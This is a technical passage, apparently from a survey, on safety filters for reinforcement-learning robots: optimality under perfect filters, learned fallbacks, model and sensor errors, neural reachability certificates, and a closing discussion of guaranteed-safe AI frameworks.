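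This drawback should be greatest when the best route runs close to the limit. On the navigation task, where the shortest path passes close to obstacles, every remedy slightly lowered A2C's return. They greatly improved its return on the pendulum and the quadrotor, where the safe region surrounds the position the robot is trying to hold.

A penalty on the reward can't restore a gradient that the projection has removed, so the policy version needs a different remedy. One option is to add the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action to the actor's training loss. This pulls the proposal from +1 to −2.5 but no further, and it penalizes only the current correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a similar term to train a four-legged robot to need fewer corrections.

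Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic to estimate the total of future corrections. The actor can then avoid situations in which the filter would have to intervene later, and its proposals can move well inside the safe set. The second critic worked better than the distance loss on the balancing and energy tasks, but worse on the navigation task, where the best actions are at the limit.

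On every task, TD3 with the filter in the policy and the better of these two remedies matched or beat TD3 with the filter in the environment and a penalty, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The comparison also used the best of four weights for each remedy, and a poorly chosen weight can worsen results, as on the pendulum, where large penalties made the environment version much worse. For a first attempt, then, it makes sense to treat the filter as part of the environment.

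### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the end

Action aliasing makes the best policy harder to find, but it doesn't put that policy out of reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove this for what they call a perfect filter. An action counts as safe if every state it could lead to belongs to the largest controlled-invariant safe set. A perfect filter φ turns a proposal a in state s into an executed action φ(s, a) such that

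- φ(s, a) is always safe;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

This is the least-restrictive filter from earlier. The barrier filter in the car example isn't least-restrictive, because it forbids acceleration at 15 m, where the car could still accelerate briefly and stop in time.

The filtered decision process treats the filter as part of the world. The agent may propose anything, but the next state and the reward depend on φ(s, a). The theorem makes three claims about it:

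1. The agent stays safe throughout training, whatever it proposes.
2. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one, because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process with fixed rules.
3. A policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy in the real world, provided that the same filter stays on.

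The third claim follows from comparing two equations. Let V(s) be the highest expected return from state s using only safe actions. It satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }.

Let W(s) be the highest expected return in the filtered process. It satisfies

W(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[W(s′)] },

where s′ is the state that follows the executed action. As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. It never produces an unsafe action, and it produces every safe action at least once, namely when the agent proposes it. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same options. Since γ is below 1, an equation of this kind has only one bounded solution, so V and W are equal in every state. A policy also earns the same return in the filtered process as in the real world with the filter on, because the executed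 actions are the same.

For example, if the car that moves in whole cells has 10 free cells ahead and its last move was 4, it can propose moving 3, 4 or 5. Moving 5 would leave too little room to slow down, so the filter changes 5 to 4. If moving 3 is worth 20 points in the long run and moving 4 is worth 22, the three proposals are worth 20, 22 and 22. Aliasing only creates a tie between proposing 4 and proposing 5, and the best value is 22 with or without the unsafe option.

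The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes. Convergence proofs usually require the agent to keep trying all relevant actions, and the learner that never proposed anything below −2.5 would not meet that condition in any reasonable time. The theorem also requires the safe set to be non-empty, which would not hold if gusts of wind could be arbitrarily strong. It compares the filtered agent only with the best safe policy, so an agent that is allowed to act unsafely may still score higher.

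### Testing with an imperfect filter

Nobody can compute a perfect filter for most robots, so Oh and colleagues tested approximate ones on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In one, a simulated car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or leaving a walled square. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside such a square. The car's sensors gave 72 and 40 readings respectively, far too many for a grid calculation. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a safety value function, and built two filters from them:

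- The value filter accepts a proposal if the learned value function rates the situation as safe.
- The rollout filter simulates the proposal followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts it only if the car comes to a stop without a violation.

Both used the standard algorithm SAC to learn the task. The baselines were Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and unfiltered SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation. Each method was trained with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

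The car never violated a constraint in training with the rollout filter, and it committed fewer violations with the value filter than with either baseline. The violations under the value filter occurred because the learned values were sometimes wrong. On the goal task, both filtered learners matched the return of unfiltered SAC, while CPO did so only after much longer training. On the circle task, the learner with the rollout filter achieved a clearly higher return than all the others, including CPO after convergence.

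The theorem doesn't predict that last result, since a filter can't create a better policy than the best safe one. The other learners evidently hadn't found that policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that a learner trying to drive fast on the circle keeps running into the wall, so preventing crashes gives it more useful data. The learner had less to gain on the goal task, because the shortest route often avoided the pillars.

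These figures exclude the training of the filter's fallback, which took 2 million steps in the simulator, 20 times the number allotted to the goal task. The violation counts cover only the task learner. The rollout filter also needs a simulator that predicts the car's movements accurately. Once trained, though, the same filter can serve any number of tasks, as long as the robot's dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

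### When the filter recognises only some safe states

A more restrictive filter lowers the best performance the agent can reach, however well it learns. Suppose the car starts at its speed limit of 10 m/s and has to drive 30 m to the wall and stop there as quickly as possible. With a perfect filter and brakes of 5 m/s², it can hold that speed for 20 m and then brake, which takes 2 + 2 = 4 seconds. If the filter's fallback brakes at only 2 m/s², the car must start to slow down 25 m from the wall and takes 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 seconds.

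Learned filters can also be too cautious. Ju and colleagues' filter predicts whether a four-legged robot will fall within a set time. In simulation, predicting half a second ahead worked best. When the prediction was extended to one second, the filter intervened more often and the robot earned less reward. Under strong disturbances, the robot sometimes also fell more often, partly because the longer prediction was harder to learn.

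*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) makes the filter less restrictive by improving its fallback. The method, PS2-RL, starts from a small region in which a simple controller provably keeps the robot safe. A state is certified if the fallback can bring the robot from there to this region within a fixed time without breaking a constraint. The filter checks this by simulation, so a badly trained fallback makes the certified set smaller but not unsafe.

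Training has two phases:

1. **Learn the fallback.** The policy earns β^N for reaching the safe region in N steps and nothing if it fails. With β = 0.99, arriving in 10 steps is worth 0.90 and arriving in 50 steps 0.61, so the policy learns to return quickly.
2. **Learn the task.** The fallback stays fixed, and a projection based on it becomes the last layer of the task policy. Training passes gradients through this layer.

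Yun and colleagues prove that the ideal result of the second phase is the best policy among those the filter can certify. It matches the best safe policy only if the filter can certify a policy that performs equally well. Their guarantee assumes exact equations of motion and no disturbances.

### What a better fallback gained

The first test was to steer a simple vehicle along a winding path that swings 2.5 m to each side, while staying within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. The second was to fly a quadrotor with ten state variables through a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 m, under a ceiling at 3 m. Both paths break the safety limits by design. Even a vehicle that followed the first path perfectly within the 1.8 m limit, and stayed exactly at the limit elsewhere, would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 m.

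The table gives the share of safe episodes, out of 1,000 for each of ten seeds, and the typical tracking error.

| Method | Vehicle: safe | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
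| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed fallback | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned fallback | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The last two rows show the effect of learning the fallback. For the vehicle, it made the certified set about 40% larger and cut the tracking error by nearly half. For the quadrotor, it raised the share of relevant states the filter could certify. That share rose from 60% to 84%, and from 35.5% to 69.3% near the ceiling, where the extra coverage mattered most.

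In the vehicle test, the low-penalty and Lagrange-multiplier learners tracked the path as well as PS2-RL, but they did so by leaving the lane. A high penalty produced policies that were safe or very nearly safe; the quadrotor's worst violation was 4 mm. But these policies had about twice the tracking error of PS2-RL and no proof of safety.

A safety guarantee alone isn't enough. The barrier filter kept every episode safe, but its condition for the quadrotor could use only thrust, not rotation, to avoid the ceiling, and the quadrotor flew far from its path.

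The comparison with the constrained methods is uneven because PS2-RL uses a complete model of the robot, while those methods learn from costs alone. The results therefore reflect the benefit of having a model as well as that of the training method. The comparison between the two fallbacks doesn't have this problem.

PS2-RL also avoids the grid calculation that limits Hamilton–Jacobi methods. Training the quadrotor's fallback took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and training the task policy took nearly 13 hours. The finished policy needed 0.62 milliseconds per decision. Yun and colleagues then added two walls in addition to the ceiling, which nearly tripled the number of conditions in the projection. Training the task policy took only 13% longer, and all episodes remained safe.

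### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

Yun and colleagues also used the quadrotor to test whether training with the filter matters. When they added the same filter only after training, every episode was still safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. The projection protects trained and untrained policies equally well, so training with it only improves how well the drone flies.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues divide training with a filter into three changes, which an engineer can make separately or together. The first is to filter every action during training. Algorithms that learn only from their current policy must store the action the policy proposed, even if the filter corrected it. Algorithms that can learn from other policies' data may store the corrected action instead, and so learn from the filter as an expert.

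They also penalise corrections, and in their experiments a penalty equal to the squared size of the correction worked best. Unlike a penalty for crashing, this one is applied before anything has gone wrong, and it reflects how unsafe the proposed action was.

The last change is to where each episode starts. Filtering actions can't prevent every violation if the simulator picks starting states at random, because some of those states already make a collision inevitable. For instance, if the simulator draws the example car's speed uniformly between 0 and 10 m/s and its distance from the wall uniformly between 0 and 20 m, the car can't avoid hitting the wall in one start out of six. To prevent this, the filter can test each start and draw another if no safe plan exists.

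In simulation and on the real Crazyflie, these changes improved final performance and reduced chattering. The drone also learned from less data and violated no constraints during training. However, learning from less data doesn't always take less time, as the slow training in the motorway study showed.

### Where earlier systems lost performance

These results help explain why some of the safeguards in the previous two sections reduced success. The motorway agent trained with its safeguard, so a mismatch between training and use can't explain its lower success rate. Part of the drop probably came from the safe distance it had to keep. At city junctions, the safeguard also blocked many safe actions, so even a perfectly trained agent would have had to wait.

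The robot arms that copied human demonstrations had a different problem, because their policies had trained without a filter. Further training with a filter might help them, whereas the junction agent needs a less restrictive one. The theorem of Oh and colleagues is consistent with both results, because it covers agents that train with a perfect filter and have as long as they need to learn.

### Taking the filter away again

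A policy that trains with a filter may come to depend on it. When Yun and colleagues removed the projection filter from their trained quadrotor policy, no episode was safe. This dependence is not a drawback if the filter always stays on, but some robots can't run one reliably. A humanoid, for example, has limited computing power and only a noisy estimate of its own position.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore try to train a policy that no longer needs its filter. They use a barrier filter in simulation and add a safety term to the reward:

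min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

Here v is the proposed velocity, v_safe is the filtered one, and h is the distance to the nearest obstacle. Suppose α = 1, σ = 0.5 m/s and an obstacle is 1 m away. The filter then allows the robot to approach at up to 1 m/s. If the policy proposes 2 m/s, the first part of the formula gives −1 and the rest gives −0.98, a total of about −2. If it proposes 3 m/s, the total is about −3. Both proposals lead to the same movement, but the reward is now lower for the faster one.

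The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives the share of layouts in which the robot succeeded.

| Used in training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

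The policy trained with only the filter performed worst once the filter was removed, worse than the one trained with no protection. The filter had prevented every collision, so the policy never learned the consequences of the unsafe actions it proposed.

The policy's ability to act safely without the filter came mostly from the safety reward. Adding the filter during training raised success without it by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance, though the difference grew to 4.1 points when the robot's movements were noisy. The filter's clearer benefits were faster learning and safety during training. The policy trained with both the reward and the filter still failed in 7.3% of layouts when run without the filter, compared with 1% when run with it.

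Yang and colleagues then used the approach to train a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran the policy on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs with steps 30 cm high, while a policy trained without the filter or the safety reward stumbled on them. Without a filter, however, the robot has no runtime check for unsafe actions, which would be a strong reason to keep a filter running in a warehouse or a home wherever the hardware allows it.

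## What happens when the model, the sensors or the specification is wrong

Every safety proof in the earlier sections is about a mathematical model of a robot, so it applies to the real robot only to the extent that the model matches it. Several of the filters in the previous section relied on exact equations of motion or an accurate simulator of the robot's movements. On a real robot, brakes can wear and sensors can miss things, and the designers can forget to list a way the robot might do harm.

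### A filter with the wrong brakes

Suppose a filter is built on a model in which the example car brakes at 5 m/s², but a wet road allows only 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the filter lets the learner continue until the car is 10 m from the wall. The car needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The mistake doesn't show up in the filter's calculations because they simulate the stop with the same 5 m/s².

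A learner can make such an error more dangerous. If it earns reward for speed, it tends to drive right up to the limit the filter allows, where a small error is enough to cause a crash. A cautious driver who always starts to brake 20 m from the wall would never find out that the filter was wrong.

The simplest remedy is to assume weaker brakes. The table shows the resulting loss of performance on a road where the car can actually brake at 4 m/s². The third column gives the car's top speed if it can see only 12 m ahead and reacts without delay.

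| Assumed braking | Distance kept at 10 m/s | Top speed with 12 m of view | Result at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | 11.0 m/s | Hits the wall at 4.5 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 9.8 m/s | Stops at the wall |
| 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | 8.5 m/s | Stops 4.2 m short |
| 2 m/s² | 25 m | 6.9 m/s | Stops 12.5 m short |

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a trade-off in choosing error bounds. Wide bounds shrink the safe set and leave the learner less freedom, and very wide bounds can leave no safe set. If the bounds are narrow, the guarantee may not apply to the real robot.

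### Reachable sets built from data

A designer without a trustworthy model can try to compute reachable sets directly from recorded motion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) does this for linear systems by keeping every model that fits the data.

Suppose a car loses an unknown amount of speed B in each tenth of a second of full braking, plus or minus a disturbance of up to 0.05 m/s. If it loses 0.46 m/s in one test and 0.52 m/s in another, B must lie between 0.41 and 0.51 according to the first test and between 0.47 and 0.57 according to the second. Only values from 0.47 to 0.51 fit both tests, which means braking of 4.7 to 5.1 m/s². For this example, the formula that Selim and colleagues use amounts to averaging the two tests and allowing the full 0.05 m/s disturbance on either side, which gives 4.4 to 5.4 m/s². That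 range is wider than necessary, but it is quick to compute and contains every value that fits the data. The planner then works out where the car could go under all the models in the range.

Nonlinear robots need more room for error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022), Selim, Alanwar and colleagues predict each step as follows:

1. Fit a linear model to the data, centred on the planned state and action.
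2. Widen the prediction by the largest errors that this model makes on the data.
3. Widen it again to cover the gaps between data points. If the true dynamics can magnify a difference by at most L, and every point has a neighbour within a distance δ, the extra margin is Lδ/2.
4. Add the known bound on random disturbances.

A new plan must avoid every obstacle and end at a standstill. If the planner can't find one, the robot falls back on its previous plan, as in RTD. The table compares this method with an unprotected learner and with RTS, which uses reachable sets from a model, by the share of runs with a collision for three simulated robots.

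| Method | Wheeled robot | Four-rotor drone | Six-rotor drone in wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected learner | 48% | 59% | 63% |
| RTS | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Reachable sets from data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Selim and colleagues recorded the data for the six-rotor drone in the wind, so its reachable sets included the wind's effect. The RTS collisions may have happened because the error bound did not cover that effect.

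The proof requires valid values for L and δ, and 500 time steps of random commands can't establish them. As with SafeOpt, a finite set of measurements can give a lower bound on L but not an upper bound. Covering the possible states and actions closely also takes far more data as the number of variables grows. Ten values for each of six variables make a million combinations. Selim and colleagues chose 500 steps because that proved sufficient in their tests, and they leave finding the minimum to future work. The data must also represent the conditions the robot will meet.

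### Recovering with a model that is still learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) lets the robot improve its model while it trains. As in SafeMPC, the designer supplies a backup controller and a region in which that controller keeps the robot safe, and a Gaussian process predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for each step. The shield accepts the learner's action only if the ellipsoids for that action and up to N subsequent steps of the backup controller stay within the safety limits, and the last ellipsoid lies inside the region.

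The risks accepted at each check add up over a run, so each one has to be tiny. Confirming by simulation, with 99% confidence, that a risk is at most 0.0001 would take about 46,000 trial recoveries per check. The ellipsoids avoid this sampling because a formula gives their size.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows the share of episodes with a violation at the end of training, calculated from some of the reported safety probabilities.

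| Task | Gaussian process shield | CPO | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Balance a pole while moving | 0% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| Drive within a speed limit | 0% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Hop without falling | 0% | 2.4% | 100% |

The shielded learner also had no violations at the end of training on the other six tasks, but it did violate constraints early in training, before its model was well calibrated. The theorem assumes a calibrated model, so it doesn't cover this early period.

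The method also assumes that the predicted states closely follow a Gaussian distribution. In Goodall and Belardinelli's statistical tests on one obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of 21 predicted steps failed to meet this assumption. Small departures may have little effect on the average prediction, but a risk of 1 in 10,000 depends on the rare outcomes in the tails of the distribution.

The perfect score on the hopping task is also misleading, because the backup controller's region was so small that the shield overrode the learner at every step. The robot collected the full reward for not falling because it stayed upright for the whole episode.

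### Detecting that the model has failed

All of these methods could still use a model after conditions have made it wrong. Fisac and colleagues therefore add a monitor that compares the model with new measurements. They write the robot's motion as a known part plus an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. A Gaussian process estimates the disturbance, and its 95% band serves as the bound for a Hamilton–Jacobi calculation of the safe set. During operation, the monitor keeps updating

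λ(s) = P(the disturbance at s lies within the bound, given all measurements so far).

The learner has control only while the robot is inside the safe set and λ is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

Suppose the bound is ±1.5 m/s², and new measurements suggest a disturbance of 1.2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3. The probability that the bound is correct is about 84%. If the fallback starts when this probability drops below 90%, it moves the robot away while the bound is still probably correct. If the system waited until the estimate reached 1.8 m/s², the probability would be only 16%, and the calculation behind the fallback would probably be wrong too.

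Fisac and colleagues tested this on real quadrotors flying between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 m apart. The first test used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² and no monitor. The drone started in mid-air with all the learner's control weights at zero, so it fell. The fallback applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about a minute, the learner could roughly follow its target height, and the drone never crashed.

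In the second test, the drone recalculated its bound and safe set after 10 seconds of flight. With so little data, the new safe set was too large. The measured disturbance soon approached the edge of the new bound, and the monitor repeatedly triggered the fallback, which kept the drone away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, the drone recalculated again. The resulting safe set was smaller, though still larger than the original, and the monitor did not intervene again.

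In the third test, the researchers switched on a fan that the drone had never encountered. With the monitor, the drone retreated from the airflow, but without it the drone hit the ground, even though the fallback allowed for disturbances of ±2 m/s².

These are real flights, but the safety model had only two variables, height and vertical speed, and a motion-capture system measured both. The monitor also depends on gradual change. It had time to react because the fan's effect grew as the drone descended, but a monitor in a car that hits black ice as it starts to brake would not. The monitor may also miss weak brakes while a car is cruising on an empty road, because it can test only the parts of the model that the robot is using.

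### Why a neural safety function loses the proof

Larger robots add a different kind of error. Even with a perfect model, their designers usually can't compute the safe set exactly, so they train a neural network to approximate the value function. For a time horizon T, the true function V satisfies

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − g } = 0,

where τ is the time remaining, g is the distance to the failure set, and H is the fastest rate at which the robot can raise V against the worst disturbance. The residual r = ∂V/∂τ − H measures how far a network is from solving the differential part of this equation.

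DeepReach trains the network to bring the error r in this equation close to zero at randomly chosen points, but the error never reaches zero everywhere. If r ≤ 0 and the network's value V ≤ g everywhere, V can't exceed the true value, so every state the network rates as safe is safe. Where r is positive, the network may rate an unsafe state as safe, yet DeepReach penalises positive and negative errors equally.

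*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains the network to underestimate safety rather than overestimate it. It builds V ≤ g into the network's formula and pushes r below −ε, where ε is a small margin. An extra training term stops the network from rating every state as unsafe. The paper proves that the exact solution to this altered problem never overestimates safety and underestimates it by at most ετ. A trained network only approximates that solution, so the proof doesn't cover it.

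Tests of the method simulated pursuits between two aircraft. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. All runs started from states that a grid calculation had shown to be safe, so a correct filter would have prevented every collision.

| Pursuit | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, simple pursuer | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Three variables, learned pursuer | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
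| Six variables, simple pursuer | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Six variables, learned pursuer | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

In the six-variable version, which describes the same chase in different coordinates, ConDR's network misclassified only about 0.06% of the unsafe states, yet the aircraft collided in 7.8% of runs against the learned pursuer. A low error rate over all states can be misleading because a capable opponent may drive the aircraft towards the few states where the network is wrong. The fallback also steers by the slope of the network's output, which can be wrong even where the output itself is right.

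The margin ε also partly protects against model error. Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the other aircraft slower than the filter assumed. Collision rates stayed roughly steady until the fractional change in speed reached about ε, then rose. A larger margin tolerated a larger mismatch but made the safe set less accurate. Assuming weaker brakes involves the same trade-off.

### Getting part of the guarantee back

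If a designer could prove that the residual never exceeds some δ, the network could overrate safety by at most δT. Counting a state as safe only when V > δT would then restore the guarantee. Givens and colleagues estimate δ by computing the residual at 200,000 random points and taking the 198,137th smallest value. Conformal calibration then gives 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of the sampled region has a larger residual. But the proof requires the bound to hold everywhere, and the remaining 1% could lie right beside an obstacle.

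For a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables, this estimate was 0.158 for ConDR. In flights past a cylindrical obstacle, the uncorrected filter reduced collisions from 8.5% to 5.2%. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, because the starting states had not been verified as safe.

A designer can also check the network by simulating the robot. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) train a value function backwards from the end of the time horizon, one short period at a time. They find the best action by comparing the predicted values with each control at its maximum and at its minimum, which avoids calculating gradients. They then simulate many runs to find a set of states from which, with very high confidence, at most 1% of runs fail.

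In one test, two cars had to pass each other beside a stranded vehicle. The procedure certified every starting state in the range of interest, but 286 of 100,000 simulated runs failed. This is consistent with the certificate, which allows up to 1,000 failures in that many runs. The certificate applies only to the simulator used and to the way the researchers chose the starting states.

Formal verification can check every state in a region, not just a sample of them. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on a procedure that searches for states where a neural network violates the safety conditions, then trains the network on these counterexamples. The procedure periodically uses a mixed-integer program to try to prove that none remain. But it first learns the robot's dynamics from data, so a successful proof applies only to the learned model,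 and the real robot may behave differently.

The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the number of state variables grows.

| Work | Largest test | Support for the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) | 5 variables | Proven upper and lower bounds that include the grid's errors |
| Givens and colleagues (2026) | 13 variables | Sampled bound on the network's residual |
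| Feng and colleagues (2026) | 80 variables | Comparison with a known solution; simulated runs for smaller systems |

The 80-variable system splits into simple parts, so it is easier than you would expect for its size, and an exact solution was available for comparison. The network still rated about 2.1% of the failing states as successful. The largest robot that Feng and colleagues certified by simulation was a quadrotor with 13 variables.

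A filter for a racing car, whose input included a map image of 128 by 128 pixels, was trained in simulation and tested on a real remote-controlled car. With the filter, the car completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision. Without it, the car collided three times in the first lap. The test shows that a filter trained in simulation can work on hardware, but ten laps at low speed can't establish a low crash rate.

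### Obstacles that the robot misses or sees late

A reachability check compares the robot's possible positions with a list of obstacles. If the sensors miss an obstacle, the check can pass a plan that goes through it, however accurate the model of the robot is. If a detector misses one obstacle in 10,000, the planner's worst-case guarantee becomes a high-probability one, and the detector's error rate determines how strong it is. Repeated scans help if the misses are independent, but a laser scanner may miss the same glass door every time.

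Much of the evidence in this field does not test the effect of sensor errors. Selim and colleagues assume that the robot senses all obstacles instantly and accurately. Feng and colleagues used motion capture to locate their car because its own 7 Hz laser scanner could not reliably track its position at higher speeds. Their ten clean laps therefore test the filter and the model, but not the car's ability to locate itself.

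Late data cause a simpler error. The real car had a total delay of about 50 milliseconds, in which it could travel 7.5 cm at its top speed. At 10 m/s, a filter that treated the last reading as current would start to brake half a metre too late. A designer who knows the delay can predict the car's present position, as RTD does. Feng and colleagues instead relied on a filter trained against worst-case disturbances to handle the delay along with other modelling errors. The filter worked in their trial, but that doesn't prove it can cope with every delay.

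### People who break the assumed rules

Other people add an uncertainty that better sensors can't remove, because the robot has to predict what they will do. Shen and colleagues describe planners that assume two approaching agents will share the effort of avoiding each other. If they need to move a metre apart, each moves half a metre. A pedestrian looking at a phone may not move at all, which leaves half the necessary gap. Newer methods estimate how much each person is likely to cooperate, but the estimate can also be wrong.

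Under not-at-fault safety, the designer guarantees only that the robot will not cause a collision, not that it will never be in one. This makes a guarantee possible even where people could always choose to walk or drive into the robot. The "legal safety" of Althoff's group, described earlier, is a version of this for traffic. For a robot arm, the equivalent guarantee is that the arm will be stationary if a person touches it.

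The objection to a guarantee that depends on assumptions is that it does not ensure that people won't get hurt, which is what they want. In the earlier example, both cars were travelling at 20 m/s, 25.3 m apart, and the planner assumed that the car in front could brake at no more than 8 m/s². If that car has better tyres and brakes at 10 m/s², ours can hit it at about 7 m/s. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, ours can hit it at nearly 16 m/s. The proof remains valid in both cases because the car in front broke an assumption, but people in either car could still be hurt.

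Fault also depends on how the designer defines it. A rule that makes pedestrians responsible for stepping into the road would allow a car to pass a row of parked cars at full speed, although a careful driver would slow down in case a child ran out. Not-at-fault safety is more useful as a minimum requirement, with a separate objective to reduce the collisions that other people cause. Researchers can then report both the total number of collisions and the number in which the robot was at fault.

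### Failures that nobody wrote down

A safety filter protects only against the failures in its specification. In the quadrotor experiments of Fisac and colleagues, the failure set contained the floor and the ceiling but no walls, and a separate controller kept the drone from drifting sideways. If that controller had failed, the filter could have classified the drone as safe while it flew into a wall.

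A filter designed only to keep the example car away from the wall will still let it brake hard enough to break a fragile load. Better brakes, more data and a faster solver won't fix this, because the calculation is correct for the failure set it was given. Testing can reveal a missing rule, but often only after the damage has happened. Adding more rules may leave the robot unable to move, since it must satisfy all of them at once.

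### Extending the method beyond robots

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar approach for advanced AI systems in general. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

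RTD's world model is the robot's equations with their error bounds, its specification is to avoid obstacles, and its verifier is the reachability check.

Critics object that outside robotics, nobody may be able to supply the world model or the specification. A car's motion depends on a few measurable quantities, and a collision is easy to define. For an AI system that gives medical advice or manages a company, the world model would have to predict how people respond, and the specification would have to define harm in situations nobody has thought of. A proof based on a poor model would be no better than the filter that assumed a braking deceleration of 5 m/s².

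In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments*, Delgrange (2026) accepts much of the objection about models. Existing methods that verify an agent while it learns often assume an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, and this assumption fails in open-ended settings, where guarantees matter most.

Proponents argue that a world model can be incomplete as long as it represents its own uncertainty. For example, a planner can use a lower bound on the strength of a car's brakes instead of the exact value. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for probabilistic models and for guarantees of different strengths, so their approach doesn't require a perfect description of the world. Designers could also begin with limited systems, such as a warehouse, where they can measure most of what matters.

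Delgrange proposes that agents keep measuring how well their world models match reality. In one example, a delivery robot finds a shortcut through a rarely used part of a warehouse. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because the robot has too little data about it. This check applies the idea behind Fisac and colleagues' monitor before the robot enters the area.

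When a specification is missing, Delgrange suggests that a language model could draft formal rules and a program that represents the environment. A verifier would check the program against the rules and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise its draft. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Such a loop could find contradictions and plans that break the rules, but the verifier has no independent way to check whether the rules match what people want. If the language model omits a rule against blocking a fire exit, the verifier can approve a plan that parks the robot in front of one.
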